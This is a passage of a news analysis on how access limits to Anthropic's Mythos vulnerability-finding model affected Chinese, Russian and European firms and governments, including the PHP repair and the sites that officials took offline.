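Chinese firms did not see the rise in disclosures that Glasswing's partners saw, so their customers may be using products with flaws that Mythos could have found. Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control, although Anthropic is a private company.

The excluded firms could still use models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Qihoo. The number of independent researchers credited with finding flaws in Chinese products rose from about 50 a month to 57. Z.ai also gave its own security partners early access to GLM-5.3, though there is no evidence that it did so in response to Glasswing. Russian firms are harder to study because few publish flaws in the international register.

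Governments friendly to the United States also depend on American companies' decisions. The Governor of the Bank of England warned in April that Mythos might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". When OpenAI helped coordinate the PHP repair, it named the American government bodies it had involved but described the others only as international partners.

European officials mostly responded by cutting off access to vulnerable sites. France's national cybersecurity agency had local government sites taken offline, including that of the Paris police, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The Dutch digital identity service also went down. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not patch quickly to consider taking their sites offline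 too. This protected the servers, but people could not use the services until the sites came back.
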